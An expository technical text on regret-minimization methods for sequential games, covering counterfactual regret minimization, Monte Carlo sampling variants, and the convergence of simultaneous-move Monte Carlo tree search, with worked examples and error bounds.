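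## Sequential games solved through counterfactual regret

The proof for matrix games assumes that payoffs stay fixed from round to round, but in the early stages of a sequential game they do not. The simplest remedy is to have each player choose a complete strategy before the game starts.

### Treating each plan as one action

If both players choose complete plans in advance, with an action for every decision point, the game becomes a single matrix. Each entry is the expected payoff for a pair of plans. These entries never change, so two learners with small regret over complete plans have average strategies close to equilibrium.

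Sequential games are difficult because a player can have so many plans. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, player 1 receives a jack, queen or king and then checks or raises. If player 1 checks and the opponent raises, player 1 folds or calls. In *Regret circuits and the Counterfactual Regret Minimization (CFR) paradigm*, Farina (2021) draws this as six decision points with two actions each. Player 1 therefore has 2⁶ = 64 complete plans, although six probabilities are enough to describe a strategy.

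The number of plans grows much faster with depth. The full three-stage tree from earlier, with simultaneous moves and two actions per player, gave each player about two million plans. Adding a fourth stage raises the number of decision points from 21 to 85 and the number of plans to about 4 × 10²⁵.

The regret bound for Freund and Schapire's rule stays fairly small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. With two million plans and a million rounds, the rule still guarantees an average regret of about 0.005. But the learner has to store two million weights and update them every round, and with a fourth stage no computer could hold the list. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) reject the conversion for this reason in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, and propose counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs a small learner at every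 information set instead.

### Counterfactual value

Each of these learners needs a payoff for every action at its information set. For a state h, let π_i(h) be the probability that player i's own choices lead to h, and let π₋ᵢ(h) be the probability that the opponent and chance allow h to be reached. The product of the two is the probability that play reaches h. The counterfactual value of an information set I for player i is

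v_i(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × (player i's expected payoff from h onwards), summed over the states h in I.

The value is counterfactual because it leaves out π_i(h), as if player i had played to reach I. The counterfactual regret for action a in one round is v_i(I, a) − v_i(I), where v_i(I, a) is the value if player i takes a at I and otherwise keeps the current strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues include the weight π₋ᵢ in the regret, while later papers include it in the value, but the resulting regrets are the same.

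In the two-stage game from earlier, Up against Left leads to matching pennies, Down against Right gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and the other two outcomes give 0. Suppose that in some round player 1 plays Up with probability 0.1 and would then show heads. Player 2 plays Left with probability 0.8 and would then show tails with probability 0.75.

- In the pennies stage, heads has counterfactual value 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and tails has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Player 1's regret for tails is 0.4.
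- At the root, Up is worth 0.2 given that player 1 would show heads, and Down is also worth 0.2. Neither has any regret.

The best complete plan, Up and then tails, would have earned 0.6 instead of 0.2. The overall regret is therefore 0.4, all of it from the pennies stage. If we also multiplied by player 1's own probability of 0.1, the regret in the pennies stage would shrink to 0.04, and the local regrets would not account for most of the loss. Player 1 avoids Up only because its plan for the pennies stage is bad, so the learner in that stage has to improve before the learner at the root can learn that Up is good.

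### Local regrets bound the overall regret

Let R(I) be the average counterfactual regret for the best fixed action at I, and let R⁺(I) be R(I) or zero, whichever is larger. The theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues is that

average overall regret ≤ Σ R⁺(I), summed over all of the player's information sets.

Overall regret here compares the player with the best fixed strategy for the entire game. To prove the theorem, let F(I) be the player's average gain in counterfactual value if they had played the best fixed strategy from I onward.

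1. If the player has no decisions after I, then F(I) = R(I).
2. Otherwise, change the strategy in two steps. First switch to some action a at I and leave later play as it was, which gains at most R(I). Then improve play at the information sets I′ that can come next after a, which gains at most the sum of their F(I′). The weights fit together because, once the player has chosen a, only the opponent and chance decide which I′ comes next. So F(I) ≤ R(I) + max_a Σ F(I′).
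3. Replace every regret by its positive part, and replace the maximum over actions by the sum over all actions. Both changes can only raise the right side.
4. Apply this inequality from the end of the game back to the beginning. Each information set contributes its R⁺(I) once. At the player's first decision, F is the overall regret, which proves the theorem. If the first decision depends on a deal of cards, we can add a dummy decision with a single action before the deal.

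The learners can therefore work independently, each reducing its own counterfactual regret with a rule such as regret matching. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that a program can compute all the values, regrets and updates for a round in one pass through the tree.

### Where the proof needs perfect recall

A game has perfect recall if players never forget what they knew or did. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) defines this to mean that a player can always tell two states apart if that player took different actions or passed through different information sets to reach them. Step 2 uses perfect recall to improve play after action *a* without changing play after any other action. Step 4 uses it to count each information set only once.

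Without perfect recall, the theorem can fail even with no opponent. Suppose a player chooses A or B, forgets the choice, and then chooses A or B again.

| | Then A | Then B |
|---|---|---|
| **First A** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **First B** | 0 | 0.6 |

The second decision is one information set with two states, each with π₋ᵢ = 1. The counterfactual value of A there is 1 + 0 = 1, and that of B is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A player who always chooses B second has no counterfactual regret at either decision and earns 0.6, although choosing A twice would earn 1. This happens because the sum of 1.2 counts both states, but a player who starts with A reaches only one of them.

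Average regret can still be bounded in some games without perfect recall. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) considers players who cannot distinguish several situations whose regrets are proportional to each other up to some error. The bound then has an additional term that depends on this error and need not shrink as T grows. This matters in practice because designers of poker programs may want a player to forget details to make the game smaller.

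### How the bound grows with the tree

With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret matching keeps each R(I) at or below √K/√T. Adding up n information sets gives the bound of Zinkevich and colleagues:

average overall regret ≤ n √K/√T.

A longer game has more information sets, so the bound grows with depth. In the full tree with two actions per player, each extra stage multiplies n by about four, so the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee rises about sixteenfold.

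This sum is pessimistic, because it treats every information set as if the opponent and chance always allowed it. Lanctot and colleagues group together the information sets that follow the same sequence of the player's own actions. If the player follows that sequence, at most one set in the group can come up, so their probabilities π₋ᵢ(I) add up to at most 1 in every round. The earlier proof for regret matching shows that the total regret at I is at most the square root of K times the sum over rounds of π₋ᵢ(I)². For a group of m sets, these square roots add up to at most √(KmT) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The factor n in the bound then becomes

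M = Σ √m, summed over the player's own action sequences.

In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three information sets before acting and three after a check, so M = 2√3 ≈ 3.5 instead of 6. In general, M lies between √n and n.

The bound can be tightened further by keeping the maximum in step 2 of the proof, as Farina does when combining learners for alternative actions. The bound then includes only the information sets that a single plan can reach. In the full tree with two actions, one plan can reach 2^(d−1) information sets at stage d, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a factor of √(2^(d−1)) for that stage.

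| Stages | Information sets, n | M | Factor for a single plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 85 | 34.5 | 7.2 |

After a million rounds of the four-stage game, the three factors give upper bounds on average regret of 0.120, 0.049 and 0.010. The algorithm is the same in all three cases, so the bounds differ only because of how carefully the counting in the proof is done.

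How much M helps depends on the game. Lanctot and colleagues report M values of 45 and 32 for the two players of a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck and about 2,000 information sets in all. In a pursuit game where neither player ever knows the other's location, the values are 9,541 and 2,930, with about 20,000 information sets. Players who see so little mostly tell situations apart by their own past moves, so the groups are small and taking square roots of their sizes reduces M less.

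CFR works with any local rule whose regret grows more slowly than T. Zhang and colleagues prove that CFR with their length-preserving rule keeps total regret below a constant if the sequential game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. The original proof for CFR+, which uses RM+ and alternating updates, has a gap at the step from regret to exploitability. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repairs the proof and recovers the original bound.

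### The correct average strategy

In a matrix game, the average strategy is simply the mean over rounds. In a sequential game, the probability of action a at information set I must be

σ̄(I, a) = Σ π_i,t(I) σ_t(I, a) / Σ π_i,t(I), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here σ_t is the strategy in round t, and π_i,t(I) is the player's own probability of reaching I in that round. Perfect recall makes this probability the same for every state in I.

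The proof for matrix games requires the average strategy to earn the mean of the T payoffs against any opponent. A player can achieve this by picking one of the T rounds at random and using that round's strategy for a whole game. If the player reaches I, the picked round is more likely to be one in which the player tends to go there, so that round's choice at I should get more weight.

Suppose player 1 in the two-stage game repeats the following three rounds, while player 2 always uses the equilibrium strategy.

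| Round | Player 1 at the root | Player 1 in the pennies stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | heads |
| 2 | Up | tails |
| 3 | Down | heads |

Player 1 plays Up two-thirds of the time. The plain average gives heads probability 2/3 in the pennies stage, but it includes round 3, when player 1 does not reach that stage. The weighted average leaves out round 3 and gives heads probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium strategy.

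The plain average can be exploited. If player 2 plays Left and then tails, player 1 earns 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which is 1/9 below the game's value of 1/3. But over the three rounds neither player has positive counterfactual regret anywhere. In the pennies stage, for example, player 2's regrets from rounds 1 and 2 cancel, and round 3 has weight zero because player 1 did not enter that stage. A program whose learners have no positive regret can therefore still return a bad strategy if it averages wrongly.

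Two weights are easy to confuse here. A player's regrets at an information set are weighted by the other players' contribution to the probability of reaching it, while the average strategy is weighted by the player's own contribution.

### Learning from one play at a time

A full pass through the tree is slow. Lanctot and colleagues tested four games with between 22 and 98 million histories each, and one round of ordinary CFR took between 28 seconds and two minutes. Their alternative, Monte Carlo CFR, visits only part of the tree in each round. In outcome sampling, the version that visits the least, the program draws a single play from start to finish and updates only the information sets along it. Each round took between 46 and 150 microseconds.

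Let q(z) be the probability of drawing the play z, and u_i(z) player i's payoff at its end. If z passes through state h in information set I, the estimate of the counterfactual value of I is

ṽ_i(I) = π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h, z) × u_i(z) / q(z),

where π(h, z) is the probability that the current strategies lead from h to z. If z does not pass through I, the estimate is zero.

Dividing by q(z) applies EXP3's importance weighting to whole plays instead of single actions, and it keeps the estimate unbiased in the same way. Without this division, frequently sampled plays would count too much. Simultaneous-move Monte Carlo tree search (SM-MCTS) also runs a learner at each state, but gives it the payoffs of sampled plays without these weights.

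In the earlier round, player 2 plays Left with probability 0.8 and then tails with probability 0.75, so the true counterfactual value of tails for player 1 is 0.6. If the program draws all four choices uniformly, the play Up, Left, tails, tails comes up with probability 1/16. The estimate for tails is 0.8 × 0.75 × 16 = 9.6 for that play and zero for every other play, so its average is 9.6 / 16 = 0.6, which equals the true value.

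The program can also draw player 2's moves from player 2's actual strategy. The probabilities of those moves then appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Player 1 can therefore learn from ordinary play without knowing player 2's strategy, as long as player 1 explores enough to keep every relevant q(z) above some minimum.

The average strategy needs care here too, because most information sets are not updated in most rounds. An appendix to *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* describes a shortcut that gives the current strategy extra weight for all the rounds since the information set was last visited. It works well in tests but does not give a correct average, since the player's probability of reaching the information set may have changed since then. Dividing each update by the probability of sampling that information set avoids the bias but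 adds noise.

### Why the noise grows with depth

The probability of a play is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so it shrinks exponentially as the game gets longer. Suppose both players choose uniformly between two actions at each of ten stages, and the program samples plays from these strategies. A particular state at the last stage comes up on average once in 4⁹ = 262,144 plays. If every payoff after it is 1, its counterfactual value is 1/512, because the opponent has to make nine particular choices, each with probability 1/2. The estimate is 512 when the state comes up and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 1, or 512 times the value being estimated. With two stages, the same ratio is below 2.

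Gibson, Lanctot and colleagues (2012), in *Generalized Sampling and Variance in Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, show how this noise enters the guarantee. For any unbiased estimator, with probability at least 1 − p,

average regret ≤ (B + √(V/p)) × n √K/√T,

where B limits the difference between two estimates at the same information set, and V is the largest variance of the error in an estimated regret. In outcome sampling, B can be as large as 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of drawing any play that the opponent and chance allow. If the program samples uniformly in the ten-stage game, 1/δ is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The bound still falls at a rate of 1/√T, but it starts from a far higher level.

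Sampling can still be faster overall despite this worst case, because each round takes so little computation. In a seven-card version of Goofspiel, a game of secret bids, Lanctot and colleagues found that sampling brought exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, while ordinary CFR needed 2.5 billion. However, outcome sampling did worse than ordinary CFR in a variant of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves.

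Another remedy, external sampling, samples only the moves of the opponent and chance and tries all of the player's own actions. The sampling probability then cancels π₋ᵢ, so no small probabilities remain in the denominator. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the bound for external sampling is larger than that for ordinary CFR by a factor of only 1 + √(2/p), which is 7.3 for p = 0.05. In a game where both players make about equally many decisions, one round visits roughly the square root of the number of states in the tree.

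Gibson and colleagues keep the sampling but improve the estimates. Outcome sampling effectively assigns a value of zero to every action it did not draw, which is a poor estimate if the action is good. Their program instead plays the game out once, in a quick "probe", after each of the player's actions that it skipped. In six-card Goofspiel, using the same sampling scheme, they measured an average variance at the root of 0.133 with probes and 0.295 without. In the seven-card game, probing reached the ordinary method's final exploitability in little more than half the time.

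*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2018) uses baselines, which are guesses at the value of each action. The program divides only the difference between the payoff and the guess by the sampling probability, then adds the guess back. In the earlier bandit example, an action with a payoff of 0.6 and a probability of 0.1 had an estimate of either 6 or 0. With a guess of 0.5, the estimate is either 1.5 or 0.5, which still averages 0.6 but has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1.8.

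Zinkevich and colleagues had already used a milder form of sampling for poker, drawing only the cards at random. They applied it to a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em that treats similar hands as the same and has 1.65 trillion states. After two billion rounds, which took less than two weeks on four processors, the best possible opponent within the simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. The 2.2 figure does not cover opponents who exploit the simplification. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes Monte Carlo CFR as the most common sampling method for large games and notes that superhuman poker programs used it to compute their basic strategies.

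### A Nash equilibrium that may not be subgame-perfect

Small overall regret makes the average strategies an approximate Nash equilibrium, but guarantees little about how they play at positions that are rarely reached. Counterfactual regret is weighted by π₋ᵢ, so if the opponent stops making the moves that lead to an information set, every counterfactual regret there is zero from then on, which gives the learner no reason to change its strategy there.

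Suppose the two-stage game again includes the row Out, which ends the game and gives player 1 the full payoff of 1. Both players use CFR with regret matching and start with uniform play, except that player 1 shows heads in the pennies stage with probability 0.6. After round 1, only Out has positive regret for player 1 at the root, so player 1 chooses it in every later round. Player 2 has learned from round 1 that tails does slightly better in the pennies stage and switches to always showing tails there, and nothing corrects this because player 1 never plays Up again.

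The average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. If player 1 reached the pennies stage by mistake, they could win there nearly every time by showing tails.

Player 1's average strategy has a related weakness. Player 1's current strategy in the pennies stage moves to tails, because player 2 keeps playing Left and the stage keeps its weight in player 1's regrets. But player 1's own probability of reaching that stage was positive only in round 1, so the weighted average stays at 0.6 for heads forever.

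A best response can have the same gap, since it may do anything at information sets that the player's own earlier actions avoid. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) therefore uses the stricter counterfactual best response, which maximises counterfactual value at those information sets too. Play is still unconstrained at information sets to which the opponent's strategy or chance gives zero probability, because every action there has a counterfactual value of zero.

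## Why small regret at every decision point can miss the equilibrium

Kovařík and Lisý prove that running a Hannan-consistent rule at every state does not guarantee that simultaneous-move Monte Carlo tree search (SM-MCTS) finds an equilibrium. SM-MCTS can apply such a rule directly to the payoffs from sampled plays. This is simpler than CFR, which weights payoffs by reach probabilities and is noisy when sampled as a result. Those weights may seem unnecessary in a simultaneous-move game because both players always know which state they are in, so every state starts a smaller game with its own value.

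### How SM-MCTS works

SM-MCTS builds a tree of the states it has visited. Each node represents one state and has a separate learning rule for each player, such as EXP3 or the bandit version of regret matching. In every iteration, the program samples one play.

1. At the root, each player's rule draws an action, using only the record of earlier visits to that node. The two actions lead to the next state, where another pair of rules does the same.
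2. When play reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and finishes the game with a rollout, which usually means choosing all remaining moves at random.
3. The program sends the final payoff x to every node on the path. At each of these nodes, player 1's rule learns from x and player 2's rule learns from 1 − x. All other nodes stay as they were.

If the rules keep exploring, the tree eventually contains every state and the rollouts stop.

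Lisý and colleagues presented a general template for such algorithms in 2013 that accepts any rule for choosing actions. Earlier programs of this kind played the video game Tron and the card game Urban Rivals. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) combines the search with neural networks and discusses three rules for choosing actions: decoupled UCT, EXP3 and regret matching. Decoupled UCT applies a UCB rule separately for each player and can cycle around an equilibrium without reaching it. The paper cites convergence results for the other two, but those results concern matrix games.

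SM-MCTS is attractive because its updates stay small however long the game is. In the ten-stage game of the last section, the sampled estimate of a counterfactual value of 1/512 was either 512 or 0. In SM-MCTS, every node on the path receives a payoff between 0 and 1. EXP3 still divides this payoff by the probability of the action drawn, but with two actions and γ = 0.1 the result is at most 20 at any depth.

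The program also doesn't have to compute each player's contribution to reaching a node. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) points out that counterfactual values do not fit ordinary sampled play, because both players' choices affect how often such play reaches an information set.

Kovařík and Lisý compare SM-MCTS with Online Outcome Sampling, a version of Monte Carlo CFR for choosing moves during a game. Online Outcome Sampling converged fastest among the sampling methods in small games, but it often played worse than SM-MCTS in larger ones because its weights made it noisier.

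Working backwards from the end of the game proves that SM-MCTS converges only if the noise in the payoffs from later stages averages out when earlier rules compute their regrets, which does not always happen. At a last-stage node the matrix is fixed, so two Hannan-consistent rules earn an average payoff that approaches the node's value. The rules one stage earlier can then be treated as playing a matrix game whose entries are these values plus some noise. If that noise averages out, the same argument applies at each earlier stage up to the root.

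### A repeating pattern without regret

In Kovařík and Lisý's counterexample, player 1 alone makes the first move, choosing X or Y. X ends the game with a payoff of 0, and Y leads to matching pennies. Matching pennies is worth 1/2, so player 1 should always choose Y, and the whole game is also worth 1/2.

Suppose player 1 instead repeats Y, X, X, Y at the root. In the pennies stage, the players repeat the cycle (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails), (tails, heads), giving player 1 payoffs of 1, 0, 1, 0. The cycle advances only when play reaches that stage.

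| Round | Player 1 at the root | Coins in the pennies stage | Payoff | Payoff if player 1 had chosen Y in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | heads, heads | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | X | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | X | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Y | heads, tails | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Y | tails, tails | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | X | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | X | – | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Y | tails, heads | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 earns a total of 2 over eight rounds, or 1/4 per round, which is half the value of the game, even though there is no regret at either node.

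- In the pennies stage, each player wins two of the four visits. Each player also shows heads twice and tails twice, so the other would have won two visits with either fixed action.
- At the root, always choosing X would have earned nothing. According to the last column, always choosing Y would have earned 2, which is what player 1 earned anyway. Player 2 has only one action there and so cannot have any regret.

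On average, player 1 chooses Y half the time and both players mix evenly in the pennies stage. Player 1 could gain 1/4 by always choosing Y, which earns 1/2 against player 2's even mix. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating, so the exploitability is 1/4, even though the regrets at the nodes add up to zero.

### Why zeros count three times as often as ones

If player 1 had switched to Y in round 2, play would have reached the pennies stage for the second time. The next coins in the cycle were heads and tails, so the payoff would have been 0. Player 1 chose X in rounds 2 and 3, so the pennies stage did not change and the same 0 was still next in round 4, when player 1 chose Y. This 0 therefore appears three times in the last column, while the 1 from the first visit appears only once because player 1 collected it at the first opportunity.

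The plain average of the payoffs from the pennies stage is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Weighting each payoff by the number of rounds in which it was the next one available gives (1 × 1 + 3 × 0)/4 = 1/4. The regret at the root depends on the weighted average. In an ordinary bandit problem, the payoff of an action the player didn't take is gone by the next round, but in SM-MCTS it remains available until a play receives it.

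By this measure, player 1 loses nothing by choosing X, because player 1 does so only in rounds when Y would also have given a payoff of 0. But if player 1 actually chose Y in every round, the payoffs in the pennies stage would be 1, 0, 1, 0, an average of 1/2 per round. The policy regret at the root is therefore 1/4 per round, although the external regret is zero.

Longer waits make the loss larger. If player 1 chose X eight times between the two Ys, the average payoff would be 0.1, and there would still be no regret at either node.

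The bias arises when player 1's choice at the root is correlated with the payoff that is next in the pennies stage. If the stage paid 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, each 1 would stay next for longer than each 0, and Y would appear to be worth 3/4. Player 1 would then have a regret of 1/2 per round, and a Hannan-consistent rule would have to choose Y more often. If player 1 tossed a fair coin at the root, each payoff would be next for two rounds on average, and Y would correctly appear to be worth 1/2.

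In a 2015 version of their analysis, Kovařík and Lisý show why this definition of the payoffs in the last column is legitimate, although nobody received those payoffs and they could be defined differently. In principle, a program could run the search below every possible next state before each choice and keep each result until play reaches that state. It would be much slower but otherwise behave the same way. The payoffs in the last column would then exist before player 1 chooses an action, as the definition of a bandit problem requires.

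### Making the pattern Hannan consistent

The fixed pattern is not Hannan consistent by itself, because an opponent who knows it can win every visit to the pennies stage. As in the earlier example with ten repeated rounds, each player needs a Hannan-consistent rule to fall back on. Kovařík and Lisý use a more elaborate version of this idea, in which each rule works as follows for a small ε.

1. For a set number of visits, it plays like some ordinary ε-Hannan-consistent rule.
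2. It then follows the pattern, but on each visit it makes a check with probability ε. In a check, it takes the action that the pattern does not prescribe and tests whether the payoff fits the pattern. Each failed check counts as 1/ε deviations, to make up for the visits without a check.
3. If the estimated share of deviations is about to exceed 2ε, it goes back to step 1 for a longer period. Otherwise it continues with the pattern.

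The checks matter most at the root, because when player 1 chooses X, they don't learn what the payoff from Y would have been. After each check, the rule at the root repeats the checked action once. The payoffs from the pennies stage alternate between 1 and 0, so two extra visits keep them aligned with the choices at the root.

These rules have small regret against every opponent. If the others keep to the pattern, regret comes only from the occasional checks and is at most a constant times ε. If they deviate too often, the player keeps returning to the ordinary ε-Hannan-consistent rule. The periods in step 1 grow quickly enough that, with probability 1, the checks seriously underestimate the deviations only finitely many times.

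When both players follow these rules, their only deviations from the pattern are the checks. In the pennies stage, for example, each player deviates on a fraction ε of visits, and the other tolerates up to 2ε. An unlucky series of checks can interrupt the pattern. But once the periods are long enough, each new attempt at the pattern has at least a fixed positive probability of lasting forever, so with probability 1 one eventually does.

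Lowering ε in stages, as described earlier, then gives full Hannan consistency. Kovařík and Lisý also have to combine three rules into one, since the root and the two players in the pennies stage each follow a different pattern. They add duplicate actions to the game so that each of the three has a different number of actions, and the combined rule can then use a different pattern for each number.

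The resulting theorem is that, for some zero-sum simultaneous-move game and some Hannan-consistent rule, the average strategies in SM-MCTS converge with probability 1 to a limit that is not a 1/5-equilibrium. Any number below 1/4 could replace 1/5, because player 1 could gain 1/4 by deviating in the limit. The 2015 version used 1/4 itself, which is too high because the limit is a 1/4-equilibrium. The rule tries every combination of actions infinitely often, so unexplored parts of the tree do not cause the failure.

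### How artificial the example is

The rules are contrived to suit one particular game, and player 1's two rules combine to halve player 1's own payoff. However, the rules do not communicate during play, because Kovařík and Lisý rule out shared memory and a shared clock. Each rule uses only its own past actions and payoffs. The timing still works because the pennies stage advances only when player 1 chooses Y at the root.

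The theorem therefore shows that Hannan consistency alone cannot guarantee convergence, but not that EXP3 or regret matching would fail. Even in the example, a learning rule could detect the mistake from the payoffs recorded at the root, because Y won half the times player 1 chose it and X never won. Hannan consistency does not require a rule to make this comparison. The averaged variant, SM-MCTS-A, avoids the problem by giving the root the average payoff from the pennies stage.

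Ordinary rules can produce a temporary bias of the same kind. Suppose a rule chooses an action with probability 0.1 for as long as it yields 0. Play at later stages then improves, so the action yields 1 and the rule starts choosing it every time. After ten payoffs of each kind, the plain average is 1/2. But each 0 was the next payoff in line for about ten rounds and each 1 for only one, so the average weighted by those rounds is 10/110, or about 0.09. After another thousand ones, the plain average is 0.99 and the weighted average is 0.91.

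Kovařík and Lisý observed such jumps in a test game called Anti, in which stopping early looks attractive at every stage but the best strategy is to continue to the end. The jumps were larger when the rules explored less. They also measured the gap between the two averages at the root in four types of game. The largest gap in 50 runs eventually shrank towards zero for both EXP3 and regret matching. They suspect that SM-MCTS converges if the strategies change slowly enough, as they do in EXP3, but have not proved it.

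### Why CFR is immune

CFR updates the pennies stage in every round, even when player 1 chooses X. If the players tried to follow the same eight-round pattern, their strategies for the pennies stage would be (heads, heads) once and (heads, tails) three times in rounds 1 to 4, then (tails, tails) once and (tails, heads) three times in rounds 5 to 8.

With these coins, player 1 would win only two of the eight rounds. Player 2 would show heads in four of the eight, so player 1 could have won four by always showing heads. Player 1's average counterfactual regret in the pennies stage is therefore (4 − 2)/8 = 1/4, which equals the amount lost in the whole game. A Hannan-consistent rule that counted all eight rounds could not keep repeating this pattern. SM-MCTS counts only the four rounds in which play reaches the pennies stage, and player 1 has no regret in those.

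CFR gives all eight rounds full weight for player 1 because counterfactual regret ignores player 1's own probability of choosing Y, and player 2 has no choice at the root. This weighting allows local regrets to bound the overall regret, a result that *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) states for both players together. In their 2015 version, Kovařík and Lisý note that the corresponding bound fails for SM-MCTS, since the regrets at the nodes can add up to zero while player 1's regret in the whole game is 1/4 per round.

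Monte Carlo CFR also avoids this bias, even when it samples only one play per round, because it gives rarer visits more weight. If it samples Y in only a tenth of the rounds during a period when player 1 does badly in the pennies stage, each visit counts ten times in player 1's regrets. These weights also make Monte Carlo CFR noisy.

### Markov games

Markov games generalize the game trees considered so far by letting players receive payoffs during play and return to earlier states. Every simultaneous-move game is a Markov game, so the counterexample applies to Markov games too. Separate Hannan-consistent learners at each state therefore need some further condition to guarantee an equilibrium. Kovařík and Lisý found no earlier result in multi-agent reinforcement learning that answered whether such learners reach one. Existing methods either explicitly estimated and solved the matrix game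 at each state, or had guarantees only for repeated matrix games.

Becker and Sunberg describe Hannan consistency as precisely the property that the rule at each node must have for the search to converge. The counterexample shows that Hannan consistency is not sufficient for plain SM-MCTS. Their Simultaneous AlphaZero, a search and learning method for Markov games, builds on SM-MCTS-A.

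## Averaged payoffs and the growth of error with depth

The counterexample to plain SM-MCTS works because the root counts each 0 from the pennies stage three times and each 1 only once. Kovařík and Lisý remove this bias with a variant, SM-MCTS-A, in which each node's learning rules receive the average of all the payoffs seen so far after the chosen pair of actions, instead of just the latest payoff. Any Hannan-consistent rule that explores enough then leads to an equilibrium. If the rules are only ε-Hannan consistent, some error remains, and it can grow with the depth of the game.

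### Learning from averages

In SM-MCTS-A, every node stores its number of visits and its total payoff. After each play, it passes its parent the payoff of that play and its average payoff so far. The parent's learning rules use the average. The parent then adds the payoff of the play to its own total and passes up that payoff along with its own new average.

In the counterexample, the pennies stage pays 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so its running averages 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, … tend to 1/2. The estimate of Y at the root is soon about 1/2, however long player 1 waits between visits. Choosing X half the time then causes a regret of about 1/4 per round, so a Hannan-consistent rule must choose Y almost always.

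The drawback of averaging is that early payoffs affect the average for a long time. If the first 1,000 payoffs from a later stage are 0 and all the others are 1, the average reaches 0.9 only after another 9,000 visits.

In 2013, Lisý and colleagues used a different form of averaging, in which each node passes up only its average, so its parent computes an average of averages, and so on up the tree. Kovařík and Lisý prefer the newer form because it converges faster in practice and is closer to the plain search that programs use.

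### Guaranteed exploration

An average payoff is useful only if play keeps updating it. In the two-stage game with Up, Down, Left and Right, suppose the players reach the pennies stage once through (Up, Left), player 1 receives 0 there, and the players never choose that pair again. The root's average for the pennies stage stays at 0, although the stage's value is 1/2.

Kovařík and Lisý therefore require guaranteed exploration, which means that when both players use the rule, they play every pair of actions at every node infinitely often, with probability 1. The condition concerns pairs because two players can each try all their own actions and still miss some combinations. For example, if player 1 explored only on odd visits to a node and player 2 only on even ones, two actions that the players choose only when exploring would never be played together.

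EXP3 and the bandit version of regret matching satisfy the condition. Each player explores independently at rate γ, so if each has K actions, every pair of actions is played with probability at least γ²/K² on each visit. With ten actions each and γ = 0.1, this lower bound is 1 in 10,000.

Adding uniform draws at rate γ fixes any other rule but can add up to γ to its regret. Players can also explore without adding any regret in the limit. For example, each player can explore with probability 1/√t on the t-th visit. Both then explore at once with probability 1/t. This happens infinitely often, because the sum of 1/t is infinite, but only about 14 times in the first million visits. Lisý and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which both players explore on visits 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and call it impractical.

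### How the error builds up

Kovařík and Lisý's main theorem applies to SM-MCTS-A when both players use an ε-Hannan-consistent rule with guaranteed exploration in a game of depth D. With probability 1, the players' average strategies eventually get arbitrarily close to a subgame-perfect 2D(D + 1)ε-equilibrium, which is an exact equilibrium when ε = 0.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Let d be the number of stages left at a node, so d = 1 at the last stage, and let v be the value of the game that starts at that node. All the inequalities below hold in the long run, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

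1. At the last stage, the players face a fixed matrix, so their small regrets keep the average payoff within ε of v, as in any matrix game.
2. At a node with d stages left, assume that the averages from the next states lie within (d − 1)ε of those states' values. Some fixed action would have earned player 1 at least v if we count the next states at their true values, and so at least v − (d − 1)ε if we count them at their averages. Regret costs at most another ε. The node's average payoff is therefore at least v − dε, and player 2's regret keeps it at or below v + dε.
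3. Now let player 1 deviate at this node against player 2's average strategy, with the next states counted at their true values. The best action earns at most (d − 1)ε more than it appeared to earn from the averages. What it appeared to earn is at most ε above the node's average payoff, which is at most v + dε. The deviation therefore earns at most v + 2dε.
4. A best response for the whole game can make such a gain at every stage. Its total gain over the value is at most 2ε + 4ε + … + 2Dε = D(D + 1)ε. The same holds for player 2, so the exploitability is at most 2D(D + 1)ε.

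Every later state starts a game with fewer stages, so the bound also covers all subgames. This guarantee is stronger than the one for CFR, whose average strategies can stay poor at positions the players no longer reach.

### Two published constants

For a single stage, the theorem gives the 4ε of the earlier matrix-game bound, although adding the two players' regrets gives 2ε.

Adding the regrets also tightens the bound at the root of a longer game. The two regrets there sum to at most 2ε, and replacing the averages with true values adds at most 2(D − 1)ε. The first stage therefore contributes 2Dε to the exploitability bound instead of 4Dε. The later stages contribute 2D(D − 1)ε as before, for a total of 2D²ε.

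The 2013 theorem of Lisý and colleagues also gives a bound of 2D²ε, but their proof does not establish it. They let the possible gain rise by 2ε per stage, from 2ε at the last stage, but end the sum with 2(D − 1)ε at the root. By their bound for each stage, the last term should be 2Dε, which gives a bound of 2D(D + 1)ε. The published constants therefore differ because of this slip, not the change in averaging.

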